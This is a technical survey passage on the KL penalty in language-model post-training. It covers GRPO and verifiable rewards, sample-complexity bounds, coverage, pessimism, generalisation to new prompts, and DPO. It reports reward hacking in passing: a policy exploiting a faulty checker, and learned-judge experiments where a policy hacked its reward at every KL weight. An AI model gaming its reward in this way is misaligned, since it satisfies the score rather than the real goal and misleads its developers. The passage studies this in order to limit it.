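Much recent training uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is correct. This removes the original argument for the KL penalty, because there is no learned reward model to exploit, although a policy can still exploit a faulty checker. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores several responses to each prompt relative to one another. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, kept the penalty but moved it from the reward into the loss.

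*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength for the KL penalty varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can give better results in mathematics. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that some methods drop the penalty to allow larger changes, while others use a carefully designed one, with reported gains in reasoning and stability. It also notes that without the penalty the optimum is degenerate and puts all the probability on the highest-reward responses.

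Some reasons for dropping the KL penalty are unrelated to generalisation. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) trains a model for science and mathematics questions without the penalty because the policy and the reference model together didn't fit in the memory of two GPUs.

Developers who keep the penalty often do so for stability. In controlled experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without a KL term when reward came only at the end of a sequence. However, that penalty kept the policy close to the recent version that had generated the training samples, so it doesn't limit total drift from an SFT model. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) argues that a penalty towards a fixed model hinders progress when the policy needs to move far, but that removing it is often unwise because it helps prevent incoherent text. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system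 for assisting peer review, uses a KL weight of 0.1 to prevent over-optimisation.

The most direct recent test of that purpose is *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a 14-billion-parameter learned judge, using KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight. The paper notes that Gao and colleagues also found no measurable benefit from the penalty under their gold reward model. A larger weight might have helped, since the effect depends on $R/\beta$ and not on $\beta$ alone. But a large weight can also prevent learning altogether. *ARMOR* (2026) resumed training from the best checkpoint of a run that was starting to over-optimise, and used the penalty to keep the policy close to that checkpoint. No penalty strength made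 training both stable and productive, and at $\beta=1$ progress stalled because the penalty discouraged all changes alike.

Developers also use the penalty to stop a model from losing abilities it had before reinforcement learning. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes making the constraint depend on whether responses are correct, instead of applying it to the whole output distribution. In its experiments on models of several sizes, this gave a good balance between keeping old abilities and learning new ones.

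## Does the KL penalty reduce the amount of data needed?

Early proofs gave RLHF the same sample complexity with a KL penalty as without one, of order $1/\epsilon^2$. Since 2024, proofs have reduced the sample complexity with the penalty to order $1/\epsilon$. The reduction comes from the shape of the objective near its best policy, and it applies to the regularised gap, which includes the penalty.

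### Why small errors cost so little

Let $\pi_{r^*}$ be the optimal policy for the true reward with the KL penalty. The regularised gap of any policy $\pi$ is then

$$G_\beta(\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{r^*}).$$

The proof takes three steps:

1. As in the derivation of DPO, the closed form gives $r^*(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{r^*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$.
2. Substituting this into $V_\beta(\pi)$ makes the reference policy cancel, which leaves the average of $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{r^*})$.
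3. The divergence is zero for $\pi_{r^*}$ itself, so the first term is the best possible value and the second is the gap.

Now suppose the learner optimises against a reward model with error $e=\hat r-r^*$. Its policy $\hat\pi$ is proportional to $\pi_{r^*}\exp(e/\beta)$. For a single prompt, let $\Lambda(t)$ be the logarithm of the average of $\exp(te/\beta)$ under $\pi_{r^*}$. The divergence of $\hat\pi$ from $\pi_{r^*}$ is $\Lambda'(1)-\Lambda(1)$. For small errors, $\Lambda(t)$ is about $t\,\mathbb{E}[e]/\beta+t^2\,\mathrm{Var}(e)/2\beta^2$, and the terms with the average error cancel. What remains is

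$$G_\beta(\hat\pi)\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{2\beta}.$$

The variance is over the optimal policy's responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) shows without approximation that if the errors on a prompt span at most $\beta$, the gap is below $\tfrac34\mathrm{Var}(e)/\beta$, where the variance is instead over the learned policy's responses.

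So the loss is quadratic in the error. In the email example with $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy gives the polite reply 76% of the time. If the reward model overstates that reply's advantage by 0.1, the share rises to 79% and the regularised gap is 0.0017. If it overstates the advantage by only 0.01, the gap is 0.000018, nearly a hundred times smaller. The mistaken policy gets more true reward than the optimal one because it is polite more often, but its regularised objective is lower because the increase in the KL penalty is larger than the increase in reward.

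Without a penalty, a learner that picks the highest-scoring response loses nothing until the error in its scores is large enough to reverse the order of two responses. It then loses the full difference in reward between them. With $n$ examples, the largest difference that the data can fail to reveal is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the worst-case loss is also of order $1/\sqrt n$.

A formula from Liu's lower-bound proof covers both cases. Suppose there are two responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and one is better by $\Delta$, but the data don't show which. The best compromise is to give each half the time, and its regularised gap is

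$$\beta\log\cosh\frac{\Delta}{2\beta}.$$

This gap is about $\Delta^2/(8\beta)$ when $\Delta$ is much smaller than $\beta$, and approaches $\Delta/2$ when $\Delta$ is much larger. With 10,000 examples and $\Delta=1/\sqrt n=0.01$, the gap is 0.00012 at $\beta=0.1$, 0.0043 at $\beta=0.001$, and 0.005 with no penalty.

The mean squared error of a reward model falls roughly as $1/n$, so the regularised gap falls as $1/(\beta n)$ once the errors are small enough. Bringing the gap below $\epsilon$ then takes on the order of $1/(\beta\epsilon)$ examples instead of $1/\epsilon^2$, which is fewer only if $\epsilon < \beta$. The first section compared 100 examples with 10,000 at $\epsilon=0.01$ but left out the factor $1/\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, the 100 becomes 1,000.

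### Which policies must the data cover?

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) first proved the faster rate for RLHF in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. They also explain why earlier proofs missed it. Those proofs split the gap into how much the reward model underestimates the optimal policy's reward and how much it overestimates the learned policy's, then bounded each part separately. This didn't account for the two parts nearly cancelling when errors are small, since the two policies are then nearly the same.

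The new proof uses the inequality

$$G_\beta(\hat\pi)\le\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{mid}}}\big[e^2\big],$$

where $\pi_{\text{mid}}$ is the optimal policy for some reward between $r^*$ and $\hat r$. Nobody knows in advance which policy this is, so Zhao and colleagues assume very broad coverage. Their coefficient $D^2$ is the largest factor by which a squared error on any single response can exceed the mean squared error over the reference policy's responses.

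Collecting data in two stages reduces the number of labels needed under this assumption. The learner first labels about $D^2/\beta^2$ responses from the reference policy and fits a reward model to them, which is enough data to bring the error on every response below $\beta$. It then trains an intermediate policy on this reward model, labels about $1/(\beta\epsilon)$ responses from that policy, and refits the reward model to all the data. After the first stage, $\pi_{\text{mid}}$ can't be more than $e^4\approx55$ times as likely as the intermediate policy to give any response, so the number of labels needed in the second stage doesn't depend on $D^2$.

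For linear rewards, a well-chosen reference policy reduces $D^2$ to about $d$. With $D^2=4096$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, the first stage needs about 410,000 labels and the second about 10,000. Using the reference policy alone would take about 41 million. These counts omit constants and a factor for the size of the reward class. The theorem covers both direct ratings and Bradley-Terry comparisons, but comparisons multiply the counts by a factor exponential in the largest possible reward. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) makes a related argument for online DPO, where a policy trained on the first batch of comparisons collects better data for the next.

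#### Pessimism

With a fixed dataset, pessimism can remove the need for broad coverage. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) subtract an uncertainty penalty from the estimated reward, large enough that, with high probability, the error $e$ is never positive. This is the KL-PCB algorithm from the previous section, in its original form for general reward classes.

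Let $\pi_t$ be the optimal policy for the reward $r^*+te$, so that increasing $t$ from 0 to 1 turns the true optimum into the learned policy. Along the way, the average of $e^2$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[e^2]=\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(e^2,e).$$

If $e$ is never positive, $e^2$ gets smaller as $e$ increases, so this covariance can't be positive. The mean squared error is therefore largest under the true optimum, so the true optimum can replace $\pi_{\text{mid}}$ in the bound. Intuitively, a pessimistic learner moves probability away from the responses whose scores it has lowered most, which have large errors.

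The data now need to cover only the regularised optimum. The main theorem assumes noisy observed rewards, and an appendix extends it to Bradley-Terry comparisons. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, prove a comparison version in which annotators protect their privacy by randomly reversing some of their reported preferences. If each preference has a 25% chance of being reversed, $n$ comparisons are only as informative as $n/4$ unaltered ones, but the regularised gap still falls as $1/n$. In the unregularised results that the paper cites for private labels, the gap falls as $1/\sqrt n$.

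#### Greedy learning

Pessimism is hard to apply to neural networks, so a guarantee for the ordinary greedy method would be more useful. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves one for comparisons. With rewards between 0 and 1, the previous section's limit of $e^{1/\beta}$ on probability ratios applies to every possible optimal policy, so data from the reference policy cover $\pi_{\text{mid}}$ automatically, to some extent. The number of comparisons that the theorem requires is

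$$\frac{6}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta+1}\,\frac{C\log(N/\delta)}{\epsilon},$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $C$ is 1 if the reference policy supplied both responses in each pair. With a million candidates, $\delta=0.05$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, this is about 200,000 comparisons at $\beta=1$, 3 million at $\beta=0.5$ and 130 trillion at $\beta=0.1$. A second theorem allows preferences that don't follow from any reward function, but its leading exponential factor is $e^{8/\beta}$.

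Some of this exponential data requirement is real, because a dataset can miss a rare response altogether, as in the previous section's example with four responses. Suppose all responses are equally good, but a greedy learner overestimates the reward of one response by 1, and that response has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the reference policy. At $\beta=0.1$ the learner will give that response 69% of the time, which produces a regularised gap of 0.57. At $\beta=1$ the same mistake would produce a gap of only 0.0001.

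Greedy learning did almost as well as more elaborate methods in the paper's simulations, but these simulations used $\beta=1$, where $e^{1/\beta}$ is only 2.7. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for online learning. The policy stays random enough to explore without extra help when the penalty is strong, but deliberate exploration gives a better guarantee when it is weak.

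The table compares the results, leaving out constants, logarithms, the factor for the size of the reward class, and the extra comparisons needed when rewards are large. $D_*^2$ is like $D^2$ but averaged over the optimal policy's responses.

| Result | Feedback | What the data must cover | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | Ratings or comparisons | Every response | $D^2/\beta^2+1/(\beta\epsilon)$, in two stages |
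| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | Ratings; comparisons in an appendix | Regularised optimum | $D_*^2/(\beta\epsilon)$ |
| Wu and colleagues | Comparisons, with random flips | Regularised optimum | $D_*^2/(\beta\epsilon)$ |
| *Greedy Sampling* | Comparisons | Reference policy | $e^{2/\beta}/(\beta\epsilon)$ |
| Ji and colleagues | Ratings | Regularised optimum | $SAC^*/(\epsilon\max\{\epsilon,\beta\})$ |

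### The fast and slow regimes

Ji and colleagues give the most complete answer, for a fixed dataset of noisy rewards with $S$ prompts and $A$ responses. Their coverage coefficient $C^*$ is the largest ratio between a response's probability under the regularised optimum and under the reference policy. They prove that the regularised gap of KL-PCB is of order

$$\min\left\{\frac{SAC^*}{\beta n},\ \sqrt{\frac{SAC^*}{n}}\right\},$$

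which, as already noted, is optimal up to logarithmic factors. The two expressions are equal at $n=SAC^*/\beta^2$, where the gap is about $\beta$. With less data the slow rate applies, and with more data the fast one does.

Suppose there are 10 prompts with 100 possible responses each and $C^*=10$, so $SAC^*=10^4$. At $\beta=0.1$ the regimes meet at about a million examples.

| Examples | Slow rate | Gap at $\beta=0.1$ | Gap at $\beta=0.01$ |
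|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $10^7$ | 0.032 | 0.01 | 0.032 |
| $10^8$ | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| $10^9$ | 0.0032 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

With 100 million examples, a penalty of 0.1 reduces the gap from about 0.01 to 0.001. But that reduction requires 100,000 examples per response, and the penalty does not reduce the amount of data needed when there are fewer than 1,000 examples per response.

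The number of responses $A$ matters in the fast regime because the optimal policy gives every response some probability. The learner has to get all of these probabilities roughly right, and small errors on many responses add up. In the slow regime, the hardest problems have many responses tied for best. An unregularised learner only needs to find one of them, but the KL penalty makes the optimal policy divide its probability among them all.

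The same two regimes appear when a learner collects its own data. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, study a problem with one prompt and $K$ responses. Total regret over $T$ rounds is of order $K\log^2T/\beta$ under a strong penalty and of order $\sqrt{KT}$ under a weak one, regardless of $\beta$. Regret grows more slowly with $T$ under the strong penalty, but the $\log^2T$ factor can delay the benefit. With $K=100$, $\beta=0.1$ and all constants set to 1, the first expression becomes smaller than the second only after about 2 billion rounds.

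### Problems with several steps

Liu extends the analysis to decisions in sequence. The rewards are known here, and the learner has to find out how the environment responds to its actions. It can request a sample of what happens after any action in any state. If there are $K$ pairs of states and actions, and decisions matter for about $H$ steps ahead, the number of samples needed is of order

$$\frac{KH^3}{\epsilon\max\{\epsilon,\beta\}}.$$

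Liu proves a matching lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, provided $\epsilon$ is not too large. With $K=1000$, $H=10$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the bound is a billion samples, compared with 10 billion under the best previous guarantee. In simulations with $H=40$, the error fell first as $1/\sqrt n$ and then as $1/n$. It stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the predicted curve (with its constants set to 1) as the number of samples per pair rose from 100 to 30 million.

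The regularised gap is again $\beta$ times a KL divergence, now between whole sequences of decisions. Summing the worst possible error at each step would give $H^4$. Liu reduces this to $H^3$ by using the relation between errors at successive steps. The $H^3$ remains because the policy can visit the same state repeatedly, so one wrong estimate counts many times. If no uncertain state can recur, the leading term for large samples grows only as $H^2$.

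None of this reduces the number of human labels needed. A model writing a single answer faces the opposite problem, because the effect of adding a token is known but the reward is not. Liu's result is more relevant to models that use tools or hold conversations, where a tool's output or a user's reply is uncertain, but it still assumes that the learner can try any action from any state.

For fixed datasets, the best bounds depend more heavily on the number of steps. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) obtains a bound of $H^7SAC^*/(\beta\epsilon)$ with pessimism, where $H$ is the number of steps and $S$ is the number of states. Without pessimism, the bound contains the factor $e^{H(H+1)/\beta}$, which at $\beta=1$ is about 400 for two steps and $10^{13}$ for five.

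### Other penalties

In their 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues show that a chi-squared penalty achieves the same $1/\epsilon$ rate as the usual KL penalty, without pessimism or any coverage factor. Under the chi-squared penalty, an error in a response's score changes the policy in proportion to the response's probability under the reference policy. The loss therefore depends on the mean squared error over reference responses, which is what the data measure. This is consistent with their simulations, where changing the reference policy affected the gap under KL but hardly affected it under chi-squared once there were enough samples. However, the chi-squared gap includes its own penalty, so its optimum also stays close to the reference policy.

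Some methods reverse the KL divergence and penalise $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, which discourages the policy from dropping responses that the reference policy gives. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves the first $1/\epsilon$ bounds for this penalty, assuming observed rewards and using pessimism. The slow rate again applies when the penalty is weak.

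### What the fast rate means for true reward

A strong penalty can make the regularised gap small without much learning. With rewards between 0 and 1, the untrained reference policy has a regularised gap of at most $1/(8\beta)$. At $\beta=12.5$, it is within 0.01 of the regularised optimum without any data.

As the first section showed, the loss in true reward can exceed the regularised gap by up to $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{opt}}\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Returning to the example with $SAC^*=10^4$, suppose the reference policy gives all 100 responses equally often and 10 of them are tied for best. A policy that spreads its probability over those 10 is $\log10\approx2.3$ nats from the reference. With 100 million examples, the guarantees are:

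| $\beta$ | Regularised gap | Cost of the penalty, $2.3\beta$ | Bound on lost true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.231 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.033 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0023 | 0.012 |

The penalty with the best regularised gap has by far the worst guarantee for true reward. This argument guarantees a lost reward below $\epsilon$ only if $\beta$ is below $\epsilon/2.3$. That makes $\beta$ smaller than $\epsilon$, so the slow regime applies and the number of examples needed is again of order $SAC^*/\epsilon^2$. Liu finds the same in problems with several steps, where approximating the unregularised optimum requires $\beta$ of about $\epsilon/(H\log A)$, which brings back the $1/\epsilon^2$ rate.

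The reward lost to the penalty can be much lower than the bound, depending on how far apart the rewards are. If the 10 best responses are 1 point better than the rest, the regularised optimum at $\beta=0.1$ gives one of them over 99.9% of the time and loses 0.0004 points of reward. If they are 0.21 points better, it gives one of them 48% of the time and loses 0.11 points, even with unlimited data. So a developer can benefit from the fast rate in true reward if good responses are better than bad ones by many times $\beta$, but no guarantee that covers all problems can rely on such a large gap.

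The fast regime also requires reward errors smaller than $\beta$, which is hard to achieve at the penalties developers use. The learned-judge experiments in the previous section used penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, while the guarantee for a million candidate reward functions and 40,000 comparisons allowed an error of 0.09 on rewards between 0 and 1. Reward scales vary between systems, so these numbers aren't directly comparable, but most RLHF training is probably in the slow regime.

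## Do the results carry over to prompts the policy was not trained on?

The fast and slow rates assume that the learner applies the closed-form policy to every possible prompt. Real training adjusts the policy on a finite set of prompts, and the policy could do well on those without improving on others. Tang and colleagues bound how far a policy's score on sampled prompts can be from its true value. Li and colleagues bound how much worse a policy trained on sampled prompts can be than the best one. In both analyses, $n$ is the number of prompts, not comparisons.

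### Three sources of error

Suppose a developer samples $K$ responses, called rollouts, to each of $n$ prompts. The score is the average of the learned reward minus $\beta$ times the log ratio

$$\ell(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

whose average over the policy's responses is the KL divergence. A few responses can have extreme log ratios, so developers often clip $\ell$ to lie between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the score differs from the policy's true regularised value by at most

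$$\underbrace{(1+2\beta\tau)\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nK}}\right)}_{\text{sampling}}+\underbrace{\sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\pi\|D)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_D[(\hat r-r^*)^2]}}_{\text{reward shift}}+\underbrace{\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}\big[\max(|\ell|-\tau,0)\big]}_{\text{KL clipping}}.$$

The sampling term comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If $N$ independent values lie in an interval of width $w$, their average is within $w\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/2N}$ of its expected value with probability at least $1-\delta$. Rewards here run from 0 to 1 and the clipped penalty from $-\beta\tau$ to $\beta\tau$, so the width is $1+2\beta\tau$. Tang and colleagues apply the inequality once to the prompts and once to the rollouts. With $n=10{,}000$, $K=4$, $\beta=0.05$, $\tau=10$ and 95% confidence, the width is 2 and the sampling term is $0.030+0.015\approx0.044$.

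Applying Hoeffding's inequality once gives a tighter bound. The average over each prompt's rollouts lies in the same interval, and these averages are independent across prompts, so the bound is $2\sqrt{\log(40)/20{,}000}\approx0.027$ for any $K$.

The clipping term measures how much of the penalty the clipped score omits. If 2% of responses have a log ratio of 20 and the rest stay below 10, the term is $0.05\times0.02\times10=0.01$. Using more prompts doesn't reduce it, because clipping changes the quantity being estimated.

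The reward-shift term is the change-of-measure bound from the section on policy drift. In that section's example with one overrated response, the term was about 0.5, more than ten times the sampling error here. A developer can't compute this term from comparisons.

### Choosing a policy after seeing the prompts

This bound requires choosing the policy before drawing the prompts. If a developer scores 100 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) on the same prompts and keeps the best, that checkpoint's score is probably too high, because picking the highest score favours checkpoints that did well by chance.

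Tang and colleagues handle this with a PAC-Bayes bound. The developer fixes a distribution $P$ over policies, called the prior, before seeing the prompts. Afterwards the developer may pick any other distribution $Q$, including one that puts all its probability on a single policy. The sampling term becomes

$$(1+2\beta\tau)\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log(8/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log(8/\delta)}{2nK}}\right),$$

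and the other two terms become averages over $Q$. The proof relies on the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, which earlier limited the change in average reward error, but applies it to distributions over models instead of responses.

With a uniform prior over $M$ checkpoints, choosing one gives $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\log M$. Picking a checkpoint on held-out prompts therefore adds little to the sampling term, which rises from 0.044 to 0.066 for 100 checkpoints and to 0.092 for a million.

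However, these checkpoints must come from training on other prompts. If the same 10,000 prompts also trained the policy, the list of checkpoints depends on them, and the prior has to cover every policy that training might have produced. If the complexity term $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is $10^6$, the sampling term is about 21, even though the score has a range of only 2. Reducing the sampling term to 0.1 would take 450 million prompts.

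A complexity of $10^6$ is reasonable for a neural network. Suppose $P$ and $Q$ are normal distributions over the weights with the same mean, and $Q$ has half the standard deviation of $P$ in every direction. Each weight then contributes 0.32 nats, so about 3 million weights give a complexity of $10^6$.

Tang and colleagues also derive a formula for this complexity when stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains the policy. They approximate late training as random motion around an optimum, which makes $Q$ a normal distribution. The approximation requires the objective to be curved and its gradients to be noisy in every direction of weight space. Transformers violate this requirement, as they do the eigenvalue condition for reward models, because some changes to their weights leave every output the same. The gradient noise in those directions is zero, and the formula gives an infinite complexity.

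### Where to clip and how many rollouts to draw

A higher clipping threshold increases the sampling error but reduces the clipping error. Let $\alpha$ be the sum of the two square roots in the fixed-policy bound, which is 0.022 in the worked example. Raising the threshold $\tau$ by a small amount $h$ adds $2\beta\alpha h$ to the sampling term and subtracts $\beta h$ times the share of responses still beyond the threshold from the clipping term. The two changes balance when that share is $2\alpha$, so clipping the most extreme 4.4% of log ratios minimises the bound in the example. With 1,000 prompts the share would be 14%. With fewer than 20, the best threshold is zero, which removes the penalty from the score.

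Tang and colleagues note that their theorems treat $\tau$ as fixed, so choosing it from the same sample is a heuristic unless the developer splits the data. The rule also makes the score more accurate for a given policy, but that does not necessarily make training safer. For example, the familiar 100-token response has probability $2^{-100}$ under the reference policy. Suppose the reward model scores it 1 and everything else 0. A policy that always gives this response incurs an exact penalty of $0.05\times69\approx3.5$, far more than it gains. Clipping at $\tau=10$ caps the penalty at 0.5, which makes the policy appear better than the reference. Recomputing the threshold from the policy's own responses would fix this case, since they all have a log ratio of 69. But if a policy gave the response 4% of the time, clipping would remove almost the entire penalty, because the rule clips the top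 4.4%.

For rollouts, the advice depends on costs. If every rollout costs the same, the bound is smallest with one rollout per prompt. Spreading 40,000 rollouts over 40,000 prompts instead of 10,000 reduces the sampling term from 0.044 to 0.030. If processing a new prompt costs $c_{\text{prompt}}$ and generating each response costs $c_{\text{response}}$, the best number is

$$K^*=\max\left\{1,\left(\frac{c_{\text{prompt}}}{c_{\text{response}}}\right)^{2/3}\right\}.$$

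Four rollouts per prompt are then best if reading the prompt takes eight times as much compute as answering it, as it might with a long document and a short answer. But this formula depends on applying Hoeffding's inequality in two steps. The tighter one-step bound doesn't contain $K$, so a single rollout is always best under that bound.

Tang and colleagues give a more reliable version based on variances:

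$$K^*\approx\max\left\{1,\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{prompt}}}{c_{\text{response}}}\cdot\frac{\text{variance between responses to a prompt}}{\text{variance between prompts}}}\right\}.$$

The rule gives three responses per prompt when costs are equal and the variance between responses is nine times the variance between prompts. All these rules are for measuring a policy's score, so they don't apply directly to training with GRPO, which needs several responses per prompt.

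### Stability when the true reward is known

Li and colleagues study the training itself, but they train the policy on the true reward, so their result does not cover reward-model error, the largest term in the bound above. The closest practical case is training on verifiable rewards with a reliable checker, although Li and colleagues also assume that the reward is linear in known features.

Their policies have the closed form with weights $\theta$ in place of the true weights $\theta^*$, and they rescale the reward so that $\beta=1$. The gradient of the training objective is then

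$$V_S(\theta)\,(\theta^*-\theta),$$

where $V_S(\theta)$ is the covariance of the features across the policy's responses to each prompt, averaged over the training prompts. Training can stop only when the remaining error $\theta^*-\theta$ lies in directions in which the responses to each training prompt never differ. If those responses differ only in politeness, the policy learns exactly the right weight for politeness and nothing about accuracy.

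If the responses differ in every direction, the only stationary point (where the gradient is zero) is $\theta^*$ itself. A finite number of training prompts is then enough to make the policy optimal on all prompts, including new ones. This is possible because the rewards contain no noise, so training resembles solving a set of equations. Li and colleagues prove that the policy becomes optimal with high probability once $n$ exceeds roughly $128\,C^4d/\sigma^2$ times a logarithm, where $C$ is the largest feature length and $\sigma$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the expected covariance.

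One test uses 20 directions, one of which is rare, and two opposite responses per prompt. Coverage is full once every direction has appeared at least once. If the rare direction has probability 0.001, about 3,000 prompts give a 95% chance of full coverage, whereas the theorem requires about 300 billion.

#### Feature coverage

Training prompts rarely cover every direction in feature space, so the main theorem replaces full coverage with a weaker condition called feature coverage. Under this condition, the features of any response to any prompt are the sum of a part that lies in the directions seen in training and a remainder of length at most $\epsilon_n$, which shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$.

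The proof uses algorithmic stability. An algorithm is stable if replacing one training prompt barely changes the trained policy's objective on any prompt. A stable algorithm can't owe much of its training score to the particular prompts it received, so that score is close to the expected score on new prompts. Li and colleagues show that the objective changes by at most

$$\frac{\Gamma}{n}+2RC\sqrt{\frac{\Gamma}{n}},$$

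where $R$ limits the length of the weights. The resulting suboptimality gap is of order $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithms.

They describe this rate as dimension-free, but $\Gamma$ depends on the smallest positive eigenvalue of $V_S$. If features of length at most 1 vary in 4,096 directions, that eigenvalue is at most $1/4096$. The stability bound is then at least 29 for $n=10{,}000$ and true weights of length 1 (which makes $R=3$ in their set-up), although rewards only range from $-1$ to 1.

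The same assumptions give a much better rate for a policy that reaches an exact stationary point. The remaining weight error affects only the remainder of each feature vector, so the reward error on every response is at most a constant times $\epsilon_n$. The previous section showed that the regularised gap is quadratic in small reward errors, so it is of order $1/n^2$ if $\epsilon_n$ is of order $1/n$.

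The guarantee therefore depends almost entirely on the feature coverage assumption. This assumption must hold for every prompt, however rare, so one new topic with unfamiliar features can violate it. Taken literally, it must also hold for every possible training set, including one that contains the same prompt $n$ times.

#### Gradient ascent

Training doesn't reach a stationary point exactly. After $T$ steps of gradient ascent on all the prompts, the gap is of order $T^{-1/4}+n^{-1/2}$. With one random prompt per step, it is of order $T^{-1/8}+n^{-1/2}$. Matching the $n^{-1/2}$ rate takes $n^2$ steps in the first case and $n^4$ in the second, or $10^8$ and $10^{16}$ for 10,000 prompts. The guarantees apply to the step with the smallest full gradient, which takes a lot of computation to identify, whereas developers usually keep one of the last checkpoints.

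In this analysis, more training makes the policy more stable because a smaller gradient means the policy is closer to the true optimum. This is contrary to standard results for non-convex problems. With a learned reward, more training can instead lead to the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

The experiments on the main theorem use simulated features and no language model. Li and colleagues trained on $n = 7$ to $22$ prompts, with features confined to 24 or 32 directions, and ran up to $50n^2$ full steps or $10n^4$ single-prompt steps. The gap fell roughly as $n^{-1/2}$, but $n^{-1/2}$ only falls from 0.38 to 0.21 over that range, so other curves might fit about as well. Each prompt reveals at most one direction in this design, so 22 prompts miss at least 10 of the 32 directions. The measured rate probably reflects how quickly random prompts cover the remaining directions.

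### DPO after a limited number of steps

DPO has no separate stage of training on prompts, so the corresponding question is whether it ranks responses correctly on new prompts. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, study this for training that stops before the loss is close to its minimum. They define the error as the share of new comparisons whose margin, the expression inside the sigmoid in the DPO loss, isn't positive. This is a lenient standard. If the reference policy gives the polite email 30% of the time and training raises that to 31%, the comparison counts as correct.

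The theorem covers single-token responses, such as yes or no, and a model in which only the last layer trains. During training, each example changes the margin on a new prompt in proportion to three factors:

- how badly the policy still fits that example;
- whether the two prompts share preferred and rejected tokens;
- how similar their features are, measured by the inner product.

Early in training, the first factor is similar for all examples, so the new prompt's margin has the right sign if its features mostly resemble those of prompts with the same preferred answer.

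To guarantee that resemblance, Im and Li assume $m$ concepts, such as risk aversion, each with one cluster of prompts that express it and one of prompts that express the opposite. The clusters are normally distributed, and different concepts lie in perpendicular directions. With $Q$ examples per cluster, training stops when every training margin is between 0.027 and 1.1, which takes time proportional to $m/\beta^2$. The error on new prompts is then at most

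$$2mQ^2e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}.$$

For one concept, the simplified bound on the error rate is below 1 only if $Q$ is above about 5.6 billion. Im and Li tested their theory on a set of personas with 500 statements per cluster, where this bound is about 227,000. They also have a tighter bound, but the theorem's stated probability of holding is positive only above about 140,000 examples per cluster.

The assumptions are also hard to meet. The standard deviation of each cluster in any direction must be at most $1/(4\sqrt Q)$, which is 0.0000033 for 5.6 billion examples, while the centres of opposite clusters are 2 apart. With clusters that narrow, one example from each would be enough to classify nearly every new prompt. Another condition limits the cosine similarity between prompts about different concepts to about 0.2, but Im and Li describe the similarity they measured in the 7-billion-parameter Llama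 2 model as high.

The theory makes a more useful qualitative prediction, that margins grow more slowly when the data contain more concepts. When Im and Li fine-tuned all of Llama 2's weights on 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 personas, margins on both training and test statements grew more slowly as the number of personas rose. This suggests that the mechanism extends beyond the last layer, at least for yes-or-no answers.

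#### Noisy labels

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, extend the approach to wrong labels and to relatives of DPO that use a squared or hinge loss. Prompts now form two groups on a sphere, one for each preferred answer. Let $\kappa$ measure how tightly each group gathers around its average direction. If the groups are far enough apart and training is short, the error is at most a constant times

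$$\exp\left(-\frac{d\,\kappa^2}{5(2+\kappa)}\right),$$

provided that the share of flipped labels is below one half by at least a constant times $\frac{2+\kappa}{\kappa}\sqrt{\log n/n}$, where $n$ is again the number of comparisons. More data don't lower this error bound, but they do increase the amount of noise that training can tolerate. With 10,000 comparisons and the second constant set to 1, a quarter of the labels can be wrong if $\kappa$ is at least 0.28. That is a relevant level, since Im and Li cite estimates that over 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a popular preference dataset, are noisy.

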